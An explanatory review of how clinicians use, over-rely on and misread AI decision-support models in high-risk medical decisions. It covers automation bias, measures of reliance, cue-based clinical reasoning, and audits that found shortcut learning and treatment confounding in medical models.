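# How clinicians use and misread AI decision-support models in high-risk decisions

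## Decision-support models, high-risk decisions and the measures of reliance

A decision-support model is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification, recommendation or written opinion about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use these models to warn of sepsis, mark suspicious areas on scans, check prescriptions and, more recently, answer questions in prose. The software's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how well a clinician will perform with it, so researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science now study clinicians and software together.

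Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, as told by Adam Hart, a nurse. The hospital would not comment on the case. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's computer system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

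The article doesn't establish that the model was wrong, because it leaves open whether the woman had sepsis, and she may well have had it. The model predicted an infection, and the order for fluids came from a protocol that staff had tied to that prediction. The catheter was a reason to doubt the treatment but had little bearing on the prediction.

### What the models produce, and when

Sepsis software typically produces a risk score that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score can arrive very early. Euronews' *AI in the hospital can generate false alarms and dangerous advice* (2025) describes hospitals using such predictions to direct nurses' work, sometimes before a nurse has assessed the patient. An image reading reaches clinicians while they are looking at the same picture, such as a box around a shadow on a mammogram or a mark on the live video during a colonoscopy.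 Treatment recommendations tend to come later still, as when a doctor already has a plan and a warning appears while they are entering the prescription.

The written opinion is the newest kind of output. It comes from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers questions in prose. Clinicians usually get a written opinion by asking for it, so their framing of the case has a good deal of influence over the answer. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that written opinions are also harder to check. A radiologist can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot, but checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes much the same reasoning as producing one. This is Sánchez's hypothesis, and no trial in the review tested it.

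In all four cases the clinician is the "final filter", a term used by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. Software that acts without a clinician, such as the autonomous systems that screen for diabetic eye disease, falls outside the definition.

### What makes a decision high-risk

A clinical decision is high-risk when a mistake can cause death or serious harm. Clinicians often make such decisions quickly and with incomplete or conflicting information. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of that harm.

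A task that looks minor can carry high risk. Pathologists routinely estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Laboratories rely on this figure to judge whether the sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and an overestimate can lead to a false-negative result and then misguided treatment, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Not all high-risk decisions are urgent. Interviewees in Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* contrasted emergency medicine with decisions that leave time to consult colleagues and read the literature.

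### Reading a model's accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition it is meant to detect. The model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of the patients without it (its specificity).

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
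| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16 are true, so the positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with an alarm really has the condition, is 14%. This is low because the condition is rare, not because the model is faulty. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 98 false alarms. On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the same model gives 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%.

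Overall accuracy is close to useless in this setting. The model classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a model that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

"False positive rate" is also confusing, because people use it both for the share of healthy patients who get an alarm (10% in the example) and for the share of alarms that are false (86%). Health Education England gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer a false positive rate of 75%. That figure makes sense only as the share of raised results that are not cancer, because fewer than three quarters of healthy men test positive.

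Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If the model in the example gave only an alarm or no alarm, the sick patient would rank higher in 72% of such pairs, lower in 2%, and tie in 26%. Counting the ties as half gives an AUC of 0.85.

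A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, predicted risks match actual rates, so about 14 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 14% should have the condition. If the screen showed "80% risk" beside each of the 114 alarms, the AUC would still be 0.85, but a doctor who believed the number would be badly misled.

Real models vary a lot on these measures. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was only 0.63. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of its alarms were true. Epic has since released a second version, which it says performs better. In a large Swedish trial of mammography, radiologists with AI support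 reached a sensitivity of 80.5%, almost the same as in the invented example, but with a specificity of 98.5%. For every 1,000 women, they found 6.4 cancers and raised roughly 15 false alarms, compared with 98 in the example, because specificity largely determines the number of false alarms when a condition is rare.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, recounts that autopilots had failed to eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent and impaired their decisions. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking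 and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Clinicians make commission errors when they follow wrong advice from software. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. Omission errors, in which clinicians miss a problem that the software failed to flag, leave less of a trace, so detecting them takes an experiment. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) compared people who prescribed with and without software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning it should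 have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software at all. They apparently took the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

A closely related problem is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been dependable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Improving a model may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

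Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. Automation bias is a psychological explanation for this, but a doctor can also over-rely after careful thought because the case was hard. Under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right, and it has its own causes. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and an AI system's advice. Those who overrated their own performance relied on the system less than the others did.

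In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. For example, a person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about what clinicians will do with a wrong alert.

### Three measures of reliance

Experimenters borrowed their basic set-up from research on human advice. In that research, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides how to use it. The participant gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer.

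When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 20%, sees the model's figure of 60%, and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means the doctor fully adopted its figure. If the doctor had moved away from the advice, to 10%, the value would be −0.25. If the doctor's first estimate had matched the model's, the value would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

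Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, a "weight of advice" of about 0.30. They also cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI, in which the weight was about 0.54. They repeat the suggestion that moving halfway is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned, but this can only hold if the doctor and the model are about equally accurate. The weight of advice does not depend on who was right, so a value of 0.54 could reflect very good or very bad judgement.

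Some researchers avoid negative values by using absolute distances, dividing the size of the doctor's move by that move plus the remaining gap to the advice. This can make a move away from the advice look like mild reliance on it. For example, the doctor who dropped from 20% to 10% after seeing a prediction of 60% scores 0.17.

For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that do take account of who was right:

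relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician switched to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ⁠÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the model wrong

Both ratios leave out cases where the clinician and model agreed from the start, because there is no way to tell whose judgement prevailed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that older counts of over-reliance include these cases. Under those counts, a doctor who reached the same wrong answer as the model before seeing its output, and kept that answer, has over-relied on the model.

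### How accuracy can rise while doctors abandon right answers

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, doctors working alone get 70 right and the model gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 cases and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right on 20 and the doctors are right on 10. Three groups of doctors then see the model's answers, and the groups differ only in how readily they change their own answers to match.

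| Group | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Right answers kept (of 10) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 10 | 9 | 50% | 90% | 79 |
| Trusting | 15 | 4 | 75% | 40% | 79 |
| Very trusting | 18 | 3 | 90% | 30% | 81 |

The wary and trusting groups both improve in accuracy from 70 to 79, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. But the wary doctors gave up one right answer and the trusting doctors gave up six. The very trusting group has the highest accuracy, even though it gave up seven of the ten right answers it should have kept. A model that is more accurate than its users will be right in most disagreements, so deferring to it more often gains more right answers than it loses, and average accuracy does not show the losses.

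Whether those losses matter depends on which cases they involve. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person with the model outperforms both the person alone and the model alone. The very trusting group passes that test, with 81 against the model's 80, and the wary group fails. This verdict seems wrong if the seven abandoned answers include a case of sepsis that the doctor had already spotted. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could judge appropriateness on ethical grounds instead.

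A less accurate model reverses the balance. Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on crowd workers who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the advice was wrong. The 100 participants who saw advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. They kept most of their right answers, but their accuracy still fell from 55.5% to 53.9%.

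Something like the invented pattern has occurred among medical specialists. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's prediction. The average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to about 12.0. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts switched sides to agree with the model. Although the average error had fallen, 38 of these switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and only 29 corrected a mistake.

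Some of those switches may have had nothing to do with the model. Estimates of this sort vary a good deal, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without the model, so it cannot show how many experts would have switched anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The 560 include assessments where the error could not occur because the model was right. By the same calculation, the trusting doctors in the table have a rate of 6%, even though they gave up 60% of the right answers that the model contradicted.

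Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this problem, but measuring them requires a person's initial answer, given before the advice appears. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected an initial answer, but 20 also tested lay people rather than professionals. On a ward, clinicians often have no initial answer to give. In Nevada, the flag came up before Hart had examined the patient. Asking for an initial answer may also change behaviour. He and colleagues note that other researchers have made people commit to an answer before seeing the advice in order to reduce over-reliance. Experiments that collect an initial answer may therefore understate how often clinicians follow a wrong alert that reaches them before they have formed a view.

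## How clinicians reason with context, and what a model leaves out

In Nevada, Hart saw from one visible detail that the standard order for fluids could be dangerous. Psychologists call such a detail a cue, and much of experienced clinicians' speed comes from knowing which cues to look for. Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler, Melissa McCradden and colleagues built a theory on this in *Medical artificial intelligence for clinicians*, a 2024 paper in The Lancet Digital Health. They argue that clinicians reason from cues in context, but developers remove the context when they build a model, so clinicians and models are poorly matched. The paper draws on existing research and contains no new experiment.

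### Cues and good-enough decisions

The theory begins with the limits of working memory. As Greengrass notes in *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026), people can hold only four or five items at a time and lose them within 10 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them. A patient in intensive care produces far more information than that.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, worked out what such limits mean for the theory of rational choice. In the classical theory, a person lists every option, estimates the probability and value of each outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Simon pointed out that people have neither the time nor the computing power for this. Instead, they go through the options until they find one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Bounded rationality is the general idea that people reason within limits of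 time, information and attention.

Clinicians can safely settle for a good-enough option only if they look at the right things first. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Tikhomirov paper, describes cue utilisation as a skill that clinicians develop with experience, which lets them notice signs that a novice would miss. For example, Tikhomirov says in the University of Adelaide's *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* that the brightness of a nodule on a mammogram can point to a specific type of tumour, and that symptoms listed on the request form can affect how sensitive a radiologist is to features in the image.

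Clinicians are often reasoning soundly when a line about symptoms on a form changes how they read an image, though it may look like bias. The symptoms change the chance that the patient has the disease. For the same reason, an alarm is more likely to be right on a ward where the condition is common. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue more generally in *Rational Choice in Context* that contexts often supply information, so a choice that changes with the context need not be irrational.

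Simon's account leaves open whether good-enough decisions are also accurate. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that they can be, provided the decision rule suits the structure of its environment, a fit known as ecological rationality. Suppose three yes-or-no signs of a disease deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1. A patient with the heaviest sign scores at least 4, and a patient without it scores at most 3. A doctor who compares two patients on the heaviest sign, and moves down the list only to break a tie, will always rank them the same way as a computer that adds up all three. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the shortcut can fail because the two lesser signs together outweigh the heaviest.

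Sometimes the simple rule is actually better. A rule's expected squared error on new patients has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from using too simple a rule, variance is the error from fitting chance patterns in one particular set of patients, and noise is the error nobody can remove. Ignoring information tends to raise bias and lower variance, which is worthwhile when records are few or conditions keep changing. With hundreds of thousands of similar records, variance shrinks and the complex model usually predicts better.

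The best-known medical example concerns chest pain. Doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, and Green and Mehr (1997) tried a rule with three questions. Patients with a particular change on the electrocardiogram went straight to coronary care. Of the others, those whose main complaint was not chest pain went to an ordinary bed, and the rest went to coronary care only if they had at least one further sign from a short list. In a small sample, the rule sorted patients better than the doctors had and at least as well as a statistical formula that weighed the signs together. This supports Gigerenzer's claim about simple rules, but it also reflects poorly on the doctors, who had the same cues.

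### One patient, two kinds of reasoning

*Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes research in which neonatal intensive care nurses correctly identified babies who were developing life-threatening infections without knowing their blood results. The nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers went through individual incidents with them and identified the cues behind their judgements, some of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings held up at other hospitals and became the basis of a training programme.

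A nurse is caring for a hypothetical two-month-old in intensive care after surgery. At 3 a.m. the baby's temperature is 36.6°C, which is normal, but the nurse has watched it fall from 37.2°C over the evening. The baby's colour is slightly worse, and the baby barely protests when the nurse flushes a line. Each sign would mean little alone, but together they resemble what the nurse has seen in other babies who turned out to have sepsis, so the nurse calls the doctor. The nurse hasn't gone through a long list of diagnoses or estimated a probability, and has ignored a monitor alarm that goes off whenever the baby kicks a sensor loose. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, calls this kind of judgement recognition-primed, meaning that a person recognises a situation as typical and this brings a workable response to mind.

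A developer who wants software to identify the same baby starts with old patient records. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap in Medical AI Towards Clinical Decision-Making* divides the work into labelling and modelling. Labelling marks each past patient as a "yes" or a "no". The international criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected or confirmed infection and an organ dysfunction score of at least 2. Suspicion is a state of mind, so in practice, as Sokol and colleagues explain, "suspected" means that a doctor ordered a microbiological test. Doctors overuse these tests, so the label depends partly on what was wrong with the child and partly on what the doctor did. A child whose infection nobody suspected or confirmed is labelled "no".

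In the modelling stage, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Anything in the records that correlates with the labels will improve the match, whether or not a clinician would think it relevant, which is how shortcut learning arises. Tikhomirov and colleagues call the process debounding, because it removes the limits that attention and clinical context place on a human decision. The model is instead limited by its dataset, or dataset-bounded, so its outputs can depend on whatever correlated with the labels in one collection of records.

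At 3 a.m. the finished model may receive a temperature of 36.6°C and nothing else that stands out. Sokol and colleagues note that a patient who is getting worse and one who is recovering can pass through identical readings, so a model that classifies single moments will give both the same prediction. A model that uses the whole series of temperatures could distinguish them, but it would still lack the baby's colour unless someone had entered it. However, the software runs without breaks and may detect a combination of small changes in laboratory values that no nurse would notice.

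Training routinely pushes the weight of a useless input towards zero, so *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* goes too far when it summarizes the theory as saying that AI cannot disregard irrelevant cues. But a model has no standard of relevance apart from the labels, so it will keep a feature that predicts the label for a bad reason. It also has no way to check the labels themselves, whereas medicine encourages clinicians to question what their teachers told them, a habit that Tikhomirov and colleagues call epistemic humility.

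### Teammate, drug or device

Many researchers describe the clinician and the model as a team. *The augmented physician* (2026) recommends using AI as a "cognitive partner", and Greengrass wants systems that adapt to the clinician's state of reasoning. Tikhomirov and colleagues think this comparison is misleading. Human teammates share an understanding of the task and think in broadly similar ways, so a surgeon can often guess where a tired junior will slip up. A clinician has no such basis for guessing where a model limited to its dataset will fail. Tikhomirov and colleagues add that models may diverge further from human reasoning as they become more accurate, even while they seem increasingly human.

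Supporters of the team picture reply that pairing a clinician with a model is worthwhile because the two differ. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls this complementarity, where the pair can outperform either member. Suppose a clinician and a model are each wrong on 20% of cases. The pair can do no better than 80% if they make the same mistakes. But if their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of cases, and someone who always knew which one to believe would be right on 96%. The same independence means they would disagree on 32% of cases, and the clinician would have to work out which one is right each time.

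Clinicians and models sometimes do better together than alone. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists did better with the model's support and the model did better with theirs. The radiologists gained most on lesions between 0.5 and 10 cubic centimetres. This is good evidence that the two complement each other, but it doesn't make the model a colleague, since a stethoscope also improves a doctor's performance. The distinction matters because clinicians expect a colleague to speak up when unsure, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

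Tikhomirov would prefer clinicians to use AI "more like a clinical drug rather than a device". In the United States, a drug's maker normally has to show in trials that the drug benefits patients, but most AI devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier device. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* puts the share at 97.1% of 1,016 authorised devices, and notes that this kind of clearance does not certify clinical benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices authorised up to December 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials.

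Marzyeh Ghassemi, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, makes a related argument in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as acetaminophen (paracetamol) without fully understanding how they work, because regulators certify each drug for specific uses and collect reports of harm once it is on the market. Ghassemi wants AI models to carry labels that give their intended use, the time and place of their training data, and their likely side effects. On this view, a hospital can use an opaque model if someone has tested it properly and continues to monitor it.

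The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model's effect depends on local records and on what staff do with its output. A good trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next than a good drug trial would be. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden also wants hospitals to run "silent trials" before they adopt a model, using data from current patients without affecting their care. These trials are a sensible way to check the model's accuracy, but they can't show how clinicians would respond to its output, because clinicians never see it.

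### The record of formulas against clinicians

Much older research casts doubt on the theory that context gives clinicians a great advantage. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, even though an interview can provide context.

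Much of the difference seems to come from consistency. Lewis Goldberg (1970) built formulas that imitated how each of 29 clinicians weighed the scores on a psychological test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they imitated, although they only applied that clinician's own weighting the same way every time. Robyn Dawes (1979) found that even formulas with equal weights for every sign did well. This research agrees with Gigerenzer about simple rules, but disagrees with Tikhomirov and colleagues about whether people apply such rules reliably in their heads.

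Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might give a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Hart's catheter was the same kind of exception to the fluid protocol. But people find too many such exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula made more wrong corrections than right ones.

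Most of these studies compared clinicians with formulas, so they don't establish how well clinicians do when they can see the formula's answer. Many of the formulas predicted outcomes that don't depend on a doctor's opinion, such as death, so the complaint about labels is weaker for them.

### Where cues mislead

Anchoring means sticking to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure means reaching a conclusion before considering the necessary evidence. Sokol and colleagues rank them as the most common causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning and report that they appear more often in experts. In *Context Is Everything or How Could I Have Been That Stupid?* (2009), emergency physician Pat Croskerry writes that most decision errors occur in fast, intuitive thinking, which depends especially on context.

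Clinicians make most of their decisions intuitively, so they would make most of their errors that way even if intuition were the more reliable method. The number of errors per decision is a better measure of reliability, and it varies a lot by setting. Sokol and colleagues give error rates of 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as dermatology and radiology, compared with around 15% in many other areas of medicine.

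People learn good cues only in settings where the cues are regular and they get feedback on their judgements. Psychologists call settings without these features "wicked". The nurses could find out soon after watching a baby whether they had been right. A doctor who gives antibiotics for a suspected infection often never finds out, because a baby who recovers looks much the same whether or not the drug was needed. Ecological rationality therefore gives little reason to trust doctors' cues in decisions like this one. By some estimates that Sokol and colleagues cite, more than 98% of newborns receive treatment that is unnecessary or too long.

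Clinicians aren't transparent either. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) argues that radiologists can explain their individual decisions moderately well at best. The neonatal nurses could not explain their judgments until researchers helped them. A model's opacity alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer a clinician.

### How much context a model gets in 2026

The claim that models lack context still holds for software with fixed inputs, such as a single scan or a set of vital signs. It applies much less to LLMs, because a clinician can give them the notes, test results and full history. Greengrass cites work in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, exceeded human baselines in listing possible diagnoses and in reasoning about diagnosis and management. LLMs also don't learn from a single yes-or-no label per patient, so the part of the debounding argument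 about labels applies to them only loosely.

LLMs depend on what somebody wrote down. First10EM, an emergency medicine blog, describes how clinicians turn unspoken impressions into information before forming hypotheses. Whoever types the prompt has already done that first step and may have made mistakes. If the notes on a baby wrongly read "settled, temperature normal", an LLM will start from a false picture. Software that transcribes consultations captures more of what people say, but not a change in skin colour that nobody mentions.

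Context can mislead a model much as it misleads a doctor, so giving a model more context will help only if the context is accurate. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports an August 2026 study in which misleading wording in the prompt swayed LLMs on radiology questions, most of all when the question included an image. Countermeasures reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Striking but irrelevant details may have been easier for the models to discount, which is further evidence against the claim that AI cannot ignore irrelevant cues. Greengrass adds that LLMs can perform relatively poorly on raw, uncurated clinical data.

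*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that population statistics cannot establish whether a particular patient fits the pattern, a problem that more context wouldn't solve. That is true, but a clinician's experience also comes from other patients. The clinician's real advantage is being able to go back and examine the patient again. An LLM can ask a follow-up question, but someone else has to do the physical examination.

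### Supporting the reasoning instead of giving the answer

Sokol and colleagues agree with much of Tikhomirov's account of the problem but would change what the software produces. They call "decision support" a misnomer for systems that give clinicians a finished conclusion to accept or reject. For the baby at 3 a.m., a conventional model might show a 62% risk of sepsis. The kind of tool they propose would project how the baby's condition might develop under different treatments, and how that projection would change if a missing blood result came back positive or negative. It might also prompt the doctor to consider evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a technique called cognitive forcing, meant to interrupt anchoring and premature closure.

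Sokol and colleagues' proposal is attractive but untested. A forecast of what each treatment would do is harder to get right than a risk score. Doctors gave antibiotics mostly to the babies they were worried about, so a model fitted naively to past records could forecast that antibiotics make babies worse. The tool would be as bounded by its dataset as the risk score is, and it could go wrong in more ways. Comparing several possible futures also takes time, and the theory started from the fact that clinicians have little time.

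### Predictions that experiments can test

If context is real information, clinicians should do better when they have more of it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is closer to Meehl's complaint than to Tikhomirov's. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. That error fits the mismatch theory well, because a radiologist who doesn't know what the model responded to can't tell whether its prediction is based on a shadow they have already taken into account.

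The theory also implies that a model will change how clinicians decide, and accuracy alone won't reveal this. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell sick from healthy patients (d′) from the readiness to call something abnormal (c, where a lower value means more readiness):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a radiologist working alone detects 80% of cancers and raises false alarms in 10% of healthy patients, giving a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. With a model, the radiologist detects 90% of cancers and raises false alarms in 15% of healthy patients. The d′ rises to 2.32 because the radiologist is better at telling patients with cancer from healthy ones, and c falls to −0.12 because the radiologist is also more willing to raise an alarm.

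*What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* applied this kind of analysis to 20 radiologists who read 1,163 cases covering 127 pathologies. With AI, the radiologists were better at distinguishing cases with disease from cases without it, but they also became more willing to report disease, which raised their false positive rate. The improvement counts against any strong version of the mismatch theory, because the radiologists benefited from a model limited to the information in its dataset. Their greater willingness to report disease is the kind of change in the decision process that Tikhomirov and colleagues want researchers to look for.

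Another prediction is that clinicians will catch more of a model's errors when doctors make similar ones, if shared ways of thinking help people anticipate mistakes. An experimenter could test this by showing clinicians two sets of wrong outputs on equally difficult cases. In the first set, the model has confused two conditions that doctors also confuse. In the second, it has responded to something no doctor would consider. Relative self-reliance should be higher in the first set. If it is the same in both, the argument against the team picture loses much of its support.

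The most direct way to test Tikhomirov's view against Meehl's is to record every case in which a clinician overrides a model's output, then check whether the clinician or the model was right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's conclusion predicts that most overrides will be mistakes. The cue theory predicts that experienced clinicians will mostly be right, but only in settings where they have had regular cues and prompt feedback to learn from.

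## Audits of models: what a correlational prediction means and how it is misread

An audit uses recorded data to compare a model's outputs with what happened to patients. Clinicians take no part in the study, but the records reflect their past decisions about whom to test, treat and send home. A model trained on such records therefore partly predicts what doctors did, which causes many of the errors that audits have found.

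### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted signs. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

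A less accurate system had made the researchers wary. It produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

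This is treatment confounding. A model trained on past outcomes predicts the risk under the care that patients actually received:

predicted risk = (share treated × risk if treated) + (share untreated × risk if untreated)

Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 7% of them die, while 27% of those who don't get it die. Their overall risk of death is 8%. Among other patients, 20% get intensive care and 7% of them die, while 12% of the rest die, for an overall risk of 11%. A model that predicts a lower risk for asthmatic patients is correct. But intensive care cuts an asthmatic patient's risk by 20 percentage points and another patient's by only 5, so a hospital that sent the lowest-risk patients home first would be sending home the patients who benefit most from intensive care.

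Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model, which draws a separate, readable risk curve for each feature, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and it found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma but did not test it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result on a common kidney test, apparently because doctors don't order it for people who look well.

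Caruana and colleagues propose that experts delete a misleading curve or redraw it by hand. Either is better than leaving the curve unchanged, but the records contain few asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home, so an expert who redraws the curve has to guess how high it should go. The method also relies on somebody noticing the problem. The asthma rule attracted attention because it was absurd, but experts might miss a wrong rule that sounded plausible.

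### Shortcuts in images and text

A chest X-ray can show which hospital took it and how the patient was treated. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on images from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. A network identified which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers technicians use to label left and right. The pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

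Chest drains are a more dangerous shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found that about 80% of the pneumothorax images in a widely used public dataset showed a drain. A model trained on that dataset had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure of 0.87 therefore came largely from patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis, and the model did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis.

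Badgeley and colleagues (2019) tested whether their hip fracture model relied on shortcuts. The model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. This is strong evidence that the model had relied on those details, although matching may also have made the remaining cases harder.

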